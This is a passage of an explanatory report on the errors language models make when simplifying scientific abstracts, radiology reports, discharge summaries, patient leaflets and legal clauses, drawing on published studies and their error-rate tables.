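The evidence is mixed on whether these errors can be reduced by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalized conclusion at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting for important work. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion at temperature 0 than at 1, mostly toward greater certainty. The studies measured different things in different models, so they could both be right. If so, setting the temperature to 0 may keep a conclusion from becoming too broad but make it too certain.

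### How people and models interpret generics

Whether a generic misleads depends on how people read it. In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense claim and a hedged claim with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how broadly the finding applied to people, how credible it was and how likely they were to share it or otherwise act on it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 separate runs each.

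Overall, participants and models rated generics as applying more broadly than the other versions. The table shows how each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How broadly it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may mean something narrower than a lay reader understands. The gap could be wider for the general public, since 179 of the 192 "laypeople" studied had a bachelor's degree.

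The models' high ratings might help explain why models write so many generics, but the link is speculative because rating a sentence and writing one are different tasks. Peters and colleagues also caution that such ratings don't reveal beliefs. DeepSeek often cited related research to justify its ratings, and that research could sometimes make a high rating reasonable.

The study also had people and chatbots choose the best wording for a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Among people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% preferred the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of runs, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, choosing "suggests" in 56% of runs and the generic in 4%. Many people found "might" too vague to be informative. To keep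 a claim tentative, a simplifier may therefore do better with "this study suggests" than with "might".

The follow-up also casts doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers have models summarize findings in the past tense. Psychologists and biomedical researchers took past-tense claims to be much narrower than generics, but laypeople took them to be only somewhat narrower. Changing "reduces" back to "reduced" may therefore do little for the readers who most need simplified text.

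## Explanations that the model adds

Plain language summaries often need definitions and background that the abstract lacks, so a checker who counts every addition as an error will penalise useful explanations. Additions still need checking, because some are false and readers who needed the explanation probably won't notice.

### What expert writers add

In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) measured how much information experts add when they write plain language summaries. They chose 200 easy-to-read summaries, mainly of Cochrane reviews, for a dataset called PlainFact. Annotators with biomedical degrees compared all 2,740 sentences with the matching abstracts and labelled 1,213 (44%) as added explanations, meaning they contained information that the abstract didn't state, paraphrase or imply.

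For 796 of the added explanations, about two thirds, the annotators found no related sentence in the abstract, so a reader couldn't check them there. One explained that high levels of uric acid in the blood cause gout by forming crystals in the joints. The other 417 explanations expanded on something in the abstract. The table shows what all 1,213 were for.

| Purpose of the sentence | Number | Share |
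|---|---|---|
| Background | 533 | 43.9% |
| Methods or results | 512 | 42.2% |
| Definition | 82 | 6.8% |
| Example | 10 | 0.8% |
| Other | 76 | 6.3% |

Definitions were rare, but 512 sentences reported methods or results that the annotators couldn't find in the abstract. The writers probably took many of these details from their own full reviews, so the additions could be legitimate. A model given only the abstract has no source for such details, so anything it adds about how the study was done is a guess.

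The counts are approximate because annotators often disagreed about what was new (kappa 0.43). One annotator marked "Most participants were middle-aged" as an addition because they had missed the supporting sentence in the abstract. In a harder case, the abstract called a breathing disorder the most important cause of illness and death in preterm infants, while the summary referred to babies born before 34 weeks. Preterm usually means before 37 weeks, and a third judge decided that the summary had added information.

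The annotators did not check whether the additions were true. You and Guo assumed they were, since the reviews' authors had written the summaries, but acknowledged that experts can make mistakes.

Keeping a model close to its source can make the text harder to read. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025), Llama models simplified 37 texts with and without a method for keeping the result consistent with the source. With the method, the proportion of added words fell from 0.31 to 0.23, but the Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 9.6 to 12.7. The proportion of added words includes harmless synonyms as well as new claims. The models also deleted less when using the method, which may explain much of the difference in grade.

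### Unsupported does not mean false

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two rules for deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination. The paper studies answers to factual questions, but the rules also work for simplified text if the source replaces the reference answer. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R supports c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c.

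- Faithfulness rule: the answer fails if it contains any claim for which R ⊭ c.
- Correctness rule: the answer fails if it contains any claim for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific claim, such as a name or number, that is untrue.

A reference may neither support nor contradict a claim, so a true addition can count as an error under one rule but not another. The table applies the rules to the invented trial of a drug for pain in adults with type 2 diabetes.

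| Simplified text | Faithfulness rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may slightly reduce pain at twelve weeks compared with placebo in adults with type two diabetes. | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus "A placebo is a dummy treatment." | Fails | Passes |
| The same, plus "A placebo is a weak painkiller." | Fails | Fails |
| The drug increases pain in these adults. | Fails | Fails |

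Neither rule is enough for a plain language summary. The faithfulness rule rejects the correct definition of a placebo. The correctness rule might accept "The drug reduces pain", because the source doesn't contradict it and a checker may not know whether it holds for everyone. A sensible compromise is to require the source to support every claim about the study, and every added explanation to be true. Valjakka and colleagues complain that researchers often apply the faithfulness rule when they mean to measure whether answers are correct, but do not object to the rule for summaries in general.

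The faithfulness rule can be misleading. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), five language models split summaries of cancer research into separate facts and checked each fact against the summarized paper's title and abstract. They could verify far fewer facts in the summaries written by people than in those from INSIDE, a project on prostate cancer literature.

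| | INSIDE summaries | Human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Ten language models | People |
| Intended style | Scientific | Plain language |
| Papers | Prostate cancer | Cancer papers from PLOS and eLife journals |
| Facts checked | 10,768 | 8,878 |
| Average share of facts verified | 88.9% | 61.6% |
| Share rejected by at least three of the five models | 9.6% | 40.6% |

The INSIDE summaries in this comparison were for scientists, who need little background, while the human-written ones were for the public, so these figures don't show that people invent more than models do. Stenzl and colleagues think most of the gap probably comes from context that the human writers added for lay readers. The models also wrote plain language summaries, which would have been a fairer comparison, but the 88.9% is for their scientific ones.

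The test also favoured the models because they had worked from the same titles and abstracts that the checkers used, while the human writers could draw on the full papers. If a lay summary said that patients took a drug for six months, and this appeared in the paper's methods section but not its abstract, the checkers would reject a true and useful fact. Some of the rejected statements may still have been false, but finding out would require checking them against the full papers and other sources. Stenzl and colleagues call for a method that can distinguish acceptable additions from unacceptable ones.

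### Correct and incorrect additions in FactPICO

For FactPICO, the comparison of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, Joseph and colleagues had medical students highlight anything added or modified in a summary, decide whether it was factual and write down their reasons. The table gives an example of each kind of addition they found.

| Kind of addition | Source | Model's version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
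| Explanation | The trial tested botulinum toxin for neck pain in "chronic whiplash syndrome". | GPT-4 describes whiplash as "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". | Factual |
| Substitution | Patients had surgery to remove their "third molars". | Llama-2 calls these "wisdom teeth". | Factual |
| Unwarranted advice | Morphine injected into an arthritic knee worked as well as a steroid and had fewer side effects. | GPT-4 adds that if "granny or grandpa" has osteoarthritis pain, "an injection with morphine could help them better". | Not factual |
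| Aim reported as a result | The study "aimed to determine if" raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. | Llama-2 writes that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". | Not factual |

A correct addition doesn't make the whole sentence correct. Llama-2's sentence about wisdom teeth explains the teeth correctly, but it describes the trial as a study of how well two drugs worked together. It omits that the trial compared the combination with one of the drugs alone.

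The student who assessed the morphine sentence called the information "technically true" but rejected it as bad advice, so the label "not factual" covers some additions that are inappropriate rather than false. GPT-4 also omitted that doctors had injected the morphine into the joint, so a reader might imagine an ordinary injection. The phrase "granny or grandpa" is probably a result of the prompt's fifth-grade target.

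The error in the raloxifene sentence is harder to spot. Doctors already prescribe the drug for osteoporosis after menopause, so a checker relying on general medical knowledge might accept the claim. Comparing it with the abstract reveals the problem at once, because the quoted sentence describes what the researchers wanted to find out in rats.

The next table shows how many of each model's 115 summaries contained false additions, meaning additions that the students judged not factual.

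| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one false addition | 7.0% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Number of these summaries | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| False additions in total | 8 | 53 | 57 |
| Summaries with at least one contradiction of the source | 8.7% | 10.4% | 25.2% |

(The paper's running text describes 31.3% as a share of all additions, but its table defines the figure as a share of summaries, and 36 of 115 is 31.3%.)

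Alpaca mostly copied and deleted text, so it had few chances to add anything false, and its low rate is not evidence that it explained things well. The percentages also don't show how likely any one explanation was to be wrong, because they don't count the correct ones. GPT-4's summaries were three times as likely to contain a false addition as a contradiction, although the students agreed poorly on what counted as a contradiction.

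When both students had marked the same addition, they usually agreed on whether it was factual (a kappa of 0.86 for 48 additions). Agreement on which sentences contained additions was lower, at 0.65. The totals include additions that only one student judged false, so a stricter count would be lower.

### Explanations from newer models

*ReLay* gives more recent figures and comes close to the compromise of using a different standard for each kind of claim. A language model split summaries of Cochrane abstracts into single claims and separated those that restated the abstract from those that added background. GPT-5.2 then checked the restatements against the abstract and the additions against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. A claim scored 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

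The table shows the average scores for summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote itself. Readers had requested definitions, background and examples, and the last column gives the share of these that the summaries provided.

| Information about the reader in the prompt | Restated claims | Added claims | Requested explanations provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.642 | 32.9% |
| Survey answers | 0.952 | 0.509 | 55.4% |
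| Survey answers rewritten as a personal story | 0.923 | 0.488 | 52.5% |

GPT-5.2 restated the abstracts well, but its additions had much weaker support. The other four models in the study showed the same pattern. Without information about the reader, they scored between 0.92 and 0.96 for restatements and between 0.60 and 0.67 for additions. Tailoring GPT-5.2's summaries to readers gave them more of the explanations they wanted, but support for its additions fell further.

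A score of 0.642 does not mean that a third of the additions were false, because five passages from the research literature may omit something as basic as the definition of a placebo, which researchers seldom need to spell out. The judge agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of a sample of 77 claims, so it seems to have applied the scoring rules reasonably well, and the main uncertainty is whether the passages were a fair test.

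An addition can also mislead readers without being false. Participants in *ReLay* questioned a chatbot about some of the reviews before reading a personalized summary. On average they answered comprehension questions better than after reading expert-written summaries, but five of the 50 did worse by more than one point out of 12. The researchers read those five people's conversations and found several ways in which the chatbot might have misled them:

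- A review found that programmes in childcare settings had little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted the review.
- Another participant asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, and later missed questions about how well the treatments worked and their side effects.
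- In a conversation about two cough medicines, the chatbot emphasised that they were recommended for children over two. A later question concerned safety in children under two, and the participant chose the older group.

These cases are suggestive at best. The five participants had averaged 11 out of 12 with the expert-written summaries, so their scores might have fallen anyway. But the cases illustrate the risk that background about a treatment will distract readers from what the study found, which is a problem a fact-check would miss.

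### Invented passages

Some additions are invented results rather than explanations. In the 2023 PLABA task, a system based on GPT-3.5 rewrote, line by line, an abstract about neck and shoulder pain in Japanese women who had recently given birth. The second line stated only that the study involved 308 women who had a medical examination one month after delivery. GPT-3.5 simplified this line correctly but then added an invented technical account of the results, in which 61.4% of the women had pain, followed by a plain-language version of that account.

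Ondov and colleagues think that the prompt's format caused the error. The prompt contained pairs of sentences labelled "Original" and "Simple", and the model apparently continued this pattern. It had not yet received the rest of the abstract, so it made up text that resembled a results section.

The invented passage linked the pain to age, previous pain and work. Nine lines later, the abstract gave the real factors, which were the women's mental state, breastfeeding, a history of premenstrual syndrome and anaemia during pregnancy. GPT-3.5 rewrote that line accurately, so the finished text contained two different lists, and a reader could not tell which was real.

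Another PLABA system, based on a model called Falcon, rewrote a whole abstract at once. Its version of the abstract, which was about surgery for a detached retina, repeatedly referred to 100 eyes, a number not in the source, and included invented check-ups at three months, six months and one year. The system was unreliable in general, scoring 18.8 out of 100 for faithfulness.

*Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes an error detector designed to take account of the surrounding sentences, because unwanted additions tend to continue once they have started.

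Ondov and colleagues did not search all the PLABA output for invented passages, so their examples don't give a rate. The same GPT-3.5 system slightly outscored the human writers on accuracy. With about 120 sentences scored, one completely fabricated sentence would lower the average faithfulness score by less than a point.

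## Errors in simplified medical reports and patient information

Unlike a simplified research abstract, a simplified scan report describes the person reading it. If it wrongly says that a cancer has returned, the patient may believe it for days before seeing a doctor. More patients now read their scan reports on their own. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues note in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (2026) that US law requires the immediate release of medical records and that UK patients can read their radiology reports in the NHS App.

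### CT reports for people with cancer

In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), Prucker and colleagues tested simplified reports on 200 adults with cancer who were having routine CT scans to monitor their disease. The trial took place in Munich in April and May 2025. The researchers assigned patients alternately to two groups of 100. One group received the standard report and the other a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), which a radiologist had to review.

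Simplification lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 13.69 to 8.89 and the median reading time from seven minutes to two. Patients with simplified reports also rated their comprehension much higher, with an odds ratio of 13.28 (95% confidence interval 9.31 to 18.93). This is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that they understood 13 times as much.

The ratings came from the patients themselves, who knew which kind of report they had. Someone who misunderstood a simplified report could still have found it easy to follow. A radiologist had also reviewed the reports, so the ratings don't show how patients would respond to a chatbot's unchecked version.

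Radiologists also assessed the simplified reports for errors and graded their severity.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Omissions | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Inappropriate additions | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

All of these percentages are of the simplified reports, not of the errors. Six reports in 100 had a factual error, and four of those six had a severe one. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) gives the totals for factual errors and omissions and adds "4% of which were severe in both cases", which is easy to misread as 4% of the errors.

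One report can have several kinds of error, so adding the totals could count it more than once. Depending on the overlap, between 7% and 16% of the reports had at least one error, and between 4% and 8% had a severe one.

### How 1% and 6% can both be right

A few months later, Alabed and colleagues at the University of Sheffield published a review with a much lower figure. They pooled 38 studies in which language models had simplified 12,922 radiology reports, almost half of them from a single study. Around 1% of the simplified reports "contained errors", including incorrect diagnoses, according to Eastern Eye's *AI could make medical scan reports twice as easy for patients*.

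The review's actual figure is 0.9% for clinically significant errors, meaning errors that could change the diagnosis or how severe it seems. It comes from only two of the 38 studies, which found 38 such reports among 4,037. For errors of any kind, including missing and invented information, the review gives a rate of 7.2%, based on 13 studies. (Those studies found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports, which is 4.5%. The pooled rate is higher because the statistical method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would.)

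Within one study, the error rate can depend on what counts as an error. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, radiologists checked 100 simplified CT reports on colorectal cancer, with explanations in English and Hindi, and judged three inaccurate. One wrongly assumed that the patient had already had surgery, one mistook thickening after surgery for a recurrence of the cancer, and one interpreted a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the disease was progressing. None of the 100 reports omitted a finding that required action, but 39 omitted something minor, such as a kidney cyst.

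The table puts the figures for scan reports in order.

| What counts as an error | Share of reports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 0.9% | Alabed and colleagues, two studies |
| Inaccurate report | 3% | Colorectal cancer reports |
| Severe factual error | 4% | Munich trial |
| Any factual error | 6% | Munich trial |
| Any error | 7.2% | Alabed and colleagues, 13 studies |
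| Any factual error, omission or inappropriate addition | 7% to 16% | Munich trial |
| Omission of a minor finding | 39% | Colorectal cancer reports |

The Munich trial and the Sheffield review found roughly similar overall error rates, but the rate of serious errors was 4% in the Munich trial and 0.9% in the Sheffield review. The Munich figure comes from only 100 simplified reports, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. But if it were 0.9%, a sample of 100 would contain four or more serious errors only about once in 75 tries, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

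The type of report may partly explain the difference. Reports on cancer patients often compare a new scan with earlier ones, and a model has to distinguish the effects of treatment from the disease itself. In two of the three inaccurate colorectal reports, the model failed to make this distinction. A report on a single wrist X-ray offers fewer chances for such mistakes.

All but three of the studies in the review used OpenAI's GPT models, while the Munich trial used Llama. Doctors gave GPT-4 an average of 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5 an average of 4.09. A pooled rate therefore depends on which models the studies tested, and none of the models in the review is current.

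Reviewers have to decide which errors are serious. The studies in the review typically had only two to four medical assessors, and "severe" in Munich may not mean the same as "clinically significant" elsewhere. Doctors' general ratings suggest they worry about more than accuracy. They gave the simplified reports an average of 4.45 for accuracy, but only 3.79 for having no potential for harm and 3.93 for suitability for release to patients, though the last two averages come from far fewer reports.

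*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* criticises error schemes that count every added explanation as an error. In the Munich trial, only inappropriate additions counted as errors, and they made up the smallest category.

### Errors in early ChatGPT reports

Early results were much worse. *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow* tested one of the first versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers found incorrect passages in 23 of the simplified reports (51%), omissions of relevant information in 10 (22%) and potentially harmful conclusions in 16 (36%).

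Several errors came from the abbreviation "DD", for differential diagnosis, which marks a diagnosis the doctor is considering as possible. One report had "DD distant GBM manifestation", meaning that the finding might be a distant growth of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. In ChatGPT's version for the patient, the mass "is a type of cancer called a glioblastoma". ChatGPT also described a growing mass of up to 22 mm as "small" in another report, and elsewhere described a goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland, as an infection.

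*Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* lists ten errors that GPT-4 still made with reports on the lower back after the researchers had improved the prompt. In three cases, GPT-4 didn't mention where the spinal canal had narrowed, and in three others it left out earlier surgery or the hardware implanted during it. A patient whose report mentions narrowing but not its location can't tell whether it matches their symptoms.

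### Discharge summaries

Hospital staff write a discharge summary to tell a patient's other doctors why the patient was in hospital, what happened there and what should happen next. It is usually longer than a scan report and covers more topics, so a simplified version can leave out more.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (2024), Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 simplify 50 discharge summaries from a New York hospital system in the summer of 2023. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade level fell from 11.0 to 6.2. Two resident physicians independently compared each simplified summary with its original, for a total of 100 reviews.

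| Result | Reviews out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Completely correct | 54 |
| Some inaccuracy | 46 |
| Potential safety concern | 18 |
| All required elements complete | 56 |

The two reviewers' 18 safety concerns covered between nine and 18 of the 50 summaries (18% to 36%), depending on how often both reviewers flagged the same summary. They agreed on whether a summary was completely correct only 48% of the time.

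Of the 46 inaccuracies, 24 were omissions and only four were hallucinations. One reviewer noted that a summary left out two scan findings and the nausea and vomiting that were part of the reason the patient came to hospital. When a patient had had a procedure, reviewers found the account of it incomplete in 40% of reviews.

One of the hallucinations raised a safety concern because GPT-4 gave chest pain as the reason for a hospital stay, though the account of the stay never mentioned it. Another concern was the vague phrase "gave water pills for heart problems", which could suggest that the patient's heart failure had worsened, when the patient was only resuming their usual medication.

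Zaretsky and colleagues worry more about hallucinations than omissions, because patients also receive the original and could find the missing information there. But patients who need a simplified version may not be able to find the missing fact in 1,520 words of medical language, or know to look for it.

The researchers blame many of the omissions on their prompt, which they had refined for readability. They had also designed the summary to fit on one page. But shortening does not always reduce accuracy. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists compared short and full-length simplifications of cancer scan reports. They rated the short versions higher for both factual correctness and completeness for the 30 lung cancer reports, but the results differed for colorectal cancer.

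A later test with GPT-4o still found safety problems. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts rated cardiology summaries that the model had simplified either all at once or one segment at a time. The table shows the share of 60 ratings in which the experts agreed with each description.

| Description | Whole summary | One segment at a time |
|---|---|---|
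| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible for patients | 88% | 97% |

In 12% of ratings, the experts did not agree that the text was harmless, even with the method that scored better on safety. Some of these ratings may have been neutral, so 12% is not the share of harmful summaries. Working in segments seems to have reduced omissions, but the difference in completeness was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

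*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* examines instructions for patients leaving hospital. It defines an omission as missing information that a patient needs for safe and effective care. The paper describes individual cases but gives no error rate, on the grounds that such errors are too difficult to label reliably.

### Small models for Spanish medical reports

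Hospitals may prefer small models because they can run them on their own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. Martínez, Sánchez-Gómez and Moreno tested several in a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, which their university describes in UC3M's *Nuevas herramientas de IA para simplificar informes médicos y mejorar la comunicación*. They used 50 Spanish reports based on clinical cases from a society of family doctors. Experts in accessible writing produced three plain-language versions of each, and the researchers used these texts to train and evaluate four families of models:

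- Llama 3.2, with 1 or 3 billion parameters
- Salamandra, with 2 or 7 billion
- RigoChat-v2, with 7 billion
- Medical-mT5, with 3 billion

The 3-billion-parameter Llama had the best balance of efficiency, robustness and general performance, while RigoChat-v2 did well on readability and text quality. All four families removed clinical details that patients need, invented or altered facts, and produced disjointed text. The university's announcement gives no rates for these errors, so it doesn't show whether small models are less safe than the larger ones in the Munich trial or the Sheffield review.

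The last type, incoherence, is rarely a concern with large models, and patients can see it, unlike the others. The research may soon have practical uses in Spain, where a decree that takes effect on 2 January 2027 will require public bodies, including health services, to make their documents easier to understand.

### Leaflets and other patient education materials

Many leaflets and health websites written for the public are too hard for their readers. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* reviewed 31 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of models that rewrote such material. It found that simplified texts could contain errors even when they scored very high for similarity to the original.

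Several studies measured similarity with a program that compares the words in two texts and gives a score, where 1 means identical. GPT-4's rewrites counted as "near identical" in all four analyses that used this label. But a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" share five words and score 0.85 on a simple word-count version of the measure. In a leaflet of several hundred words, adding "do not" to one instruction would hardly affect the score.

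Expert checks of the content found accuracy ranging from 48% to 100%. The 48% comes from a study of seven radiology leaflets in which experts rated Gemini's rewrites for accuracy or suitability, and they judged no more than 14% to be inaccurate. Another study found that only 52% of GPT-4's content was factually correct, but that was an outlier, and eight other studies found no factual errors in GPT-4's rewrites. The evidence suggests that most rewrites were accurate, with occasional poor results that a similarity score would not have revealed.

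Models also lost content. In one study, 95% of GPT-4's rewrites kept at least three quarters of the original information, compared with 68% of Gemini's. In another, 9% of GPT-3.5's rewrites were cut off.

The models were also unreliable at reaching target reading levels. GPT-4 often missed fifth- and sixth-grade targets, and it reached an eighth-grade target in only two of six attempts. Gemini reached its targets 83% of the time, and Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, 20%. The studies used different prompts, so these differences may not be due entirely to the models.

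A better readability score did not mean that a leaflet was easy to understand. Four of the studies examined readability, accuracy and understandability together. In their combined results for five models, readability improved in 24 of 25 analyses. Experts found no factual errors in 13 of 16 analyses, but judged the text understandable in only five of 16. None of the 31 studies collected laypeople's judgments.

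Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026) found similar results for German in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability*. Between May and July 2024, they had four chatbots simplify 60 online health texts, aiming for a grade 8 reading level. The original texts averaged grade 11.2 on a German readability formula. Microsoft Copilot came closest to the target at 9.0, followed by ChatGPT-3.5 at 10.0 and ChatGPT-4o at 10.6, while Mistral's Le Chat made the texts slightly harder, at 11.7.

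The prompt included an instruction not to reduce the content, but some of the rewrites were much shorter than the originals. ChatGPT-3.5 cut one text from 950 words to 242, and ChatGPT-4o cut another from 1,021 to 281. Removing repetition could explain some of this, but probably not a loss of almost three quarters. Copilot's versions of the same two texts had 845 and 710 words. Copilot accepted only 4,000 characters at a time, so the researchers had to enter the texts in pieces, which may be why it shortened them less.

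### How doctors' own versions compare

A model's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make similar errors. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with physicians, using 64 German reports on older patients at a clinic for people at risk of falls. Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) simplified all 64, and two physicians simplified 32 each. A sports scientist, a geriatrician and 64 older people without medical training then rated the texts without knowing who or what had written them.

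| | Physicians | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, sports scientist (median, 1–5) | 4 | 4 |
| Correctness, geriatrician (median, 1–5) | 4 | 3 |
| Completeness, sports scientist (median, 1–5) | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness, geriatrician (median, 1–5) | 4 | 3 |
| Overall rating by older people (average, 4–20) | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| Average length in characters | 2,510 | 1,523 |

The geriatrician's ratings for correctness did not differ significantly between Gemma's texts and the physicians', and the sports scientist's slightly favoured Gemma, although the medians were equal. Both experts found the physicians' versions more complete. The older people preferred Gemma's texts on every measure, including how appropriate the content was, which suggests that they did not notice or mind the missing information.

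The study reports ratings rather than error counts, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better than the 6% in Munich. But their versions weren't rated fully correct either, and a fair standard for a model would take that into account.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital assessed 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written each one. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. The two were about equally correct, but the model's were less complete. The model was drafting summaries for professionals, so the results may not apply to simplification.

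The original reports can also be wrong. The American College of Radiology's *AI in Brief* gives the share of radiology reports with errors as 20% to 60%, in a discussion of software that checks dictated reports. That is much higher than the error rates for simplification, but the figures aren't comparable because the range seems to cover everything from nonsense phrases to contradictions. A model that simplifies faithfully will pass errors in the original on to the patient, along with any of its own.

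### What the rates mean for a large hospital

Suppose a hospital releases 100,000 simplified reports a year. The table shows how many would contain errors at the Sheffield rate (rounded to 1%) and the Munich rate, and how many errors would still reach patients if reviewers caught 90% of them.

| Type of error | Rate | Reports per year | Reports per day | Reaching patients after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
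| Clinically significant | 1% | 1,000 | 3 | 100 |
| Severe factual error | 4% | 4,000 | 11 | 400 |
| Any factual error | 6% | 6,000 | 16 | 600 |

The 90% figure is an assumption and may be optimistic, because it is hard to stay alert for rare errors, especially when the text reads well. If a reviewer needs three minutes to compare a simplified report with the original, checking all 100,000 would take 5,000 hours a year, about the full working time of three doctors. If 1% of the reports contain a clinically significant error, each doctor would find one about every five hours.

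Reviewers need to compare the simplified version with the original to find omissions. At the Munich rate, 7,000 reports a year would contain an omission. Alabed and colleagues also found that simplified reports were often longer than the originals because models add definitions and explanations. They warn that the extra work could make review impractical in most radiology departments.

A second reviewer would catch more errors but double the work. The New York doctors' 48% agreement suggests that one person's check can miss many errors. However, they were judging whether a summary was completely correct, and doctors may agree more often about serious errors. None of the 38 studies in the Sheffield review tested simplified reports in routine use, so they can't show how many errors a busy radiologist would catch.

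## Errors in simplified legal text

Researchers know much less about errors in simplified legal text than in simplified medical text. The Sheffield review pooled 38 studies of scan reports, typically with two to four medical assessors each. Legal studies are fewer and mostly small, and their assessors have usually been law students, linguists or other language models rather than practising lawyers. These studies show fairly well which errors occur, but they are not a reliable guide to how often they occur.

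Simplification seems to help readers of legal text. In tests described by MIT News, nonlawyers remembered about 38% of a legal document and 45% to 50% of a plain English version, and lawyers also remembered more of the plain version. Google's randomized trial, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), also found that simplification improved comprehension of legal excerpts.

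### How small changes alter rights and duties

A contract or statute creates rights and duties through its wording, whereas a scan report only describes a body. *Data and Approaches for German Text simplification* (2023) points out that many legal texts are binding and that a plain-language version may not have the same legal function.

Words that are synonyms in everyday language can have different meanings in law. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette et al., 2025) gives an example from Quebec, where "automobile" covers only things moved by mechanical force, but "vehicle" also covers things moved by human force. If a model changes "automobile" to "vehicle" in an insurance contract, a cyclist might think the policy covers a bicycle.

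Contracts also define their own terms, often many pages before using them, so a model that simplifies one clause at a time may never receive the definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested three recent models, including GPT-6-astra, on questions about terms with special meanings. In one contract example, a model answered a question about a reporting duty incorrectly until it was given the definition, because nothing in the reporting clause showed that the term had a narrow meaning. Asking again often doesn't help, since 41% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors on a set of invented questions recurred in all ten attempts.

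Take this invented clause from a tenancy agreement, in which clause two defines "Rent" as the monthly payment plus service charges:

> The Landlord shall return the Deposit within fourteen days after the Tenancy ends, except that the Landlord may deduct any unpaid Rent as defined in clause two.

A natural paraphrase might read:

> Your landlord can return your deposit within fourteen days after you move out. They can keep it if you haven't paid your rent.

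Each change would pass in ordinary conversation, but together they misstate almost everything the tenant needs to know.

| Clause | Faulty version | What the tenant would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| "shall return" | "can return" | The landlord may choose whether to return the deposit. |
| "after the Tenancy ends" | "after you move out" | If the tenant leaves on 10 March and the tenancy ends on 31 March, the money is due by 24 March. The real deadline is 14 April. |
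| "may deduct any unpaid Rent" | "can keep it" | A tenant who owes $100 will lose the whole deposit of $1,000. |
| "Rent as defined in clause two" | "your rent" | A tenant who owes only a service charge will get a full refund. |

A sound version takes a little more space:

> Your landlord must return your deposit within fourteen days after your tenancy ends. The tenancy might end after you move out. Your landlord may first take out any rent or service charges you owe.

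The original clause has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.3, the faulty version 4.8, and the accurate version 6.2. The accurate version keeps the legal effect. It is 12 words longer than the faulty one and about a grade and a half harder, but still far easier to read than the original.

A permission becomes broader when it loses a condition, as does a duty when it loses an exception. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* includes a licence sentence whose human-written simplification omits the words "in the Modified Version". The simplification keeps "may" and the limits of five words for a front-cover text and 25 for a back-cover text, but it extends the permission to unmodified copies, which the original implicitly forbids. An editor could easily mistake the missing phrase for a minor detail about location.

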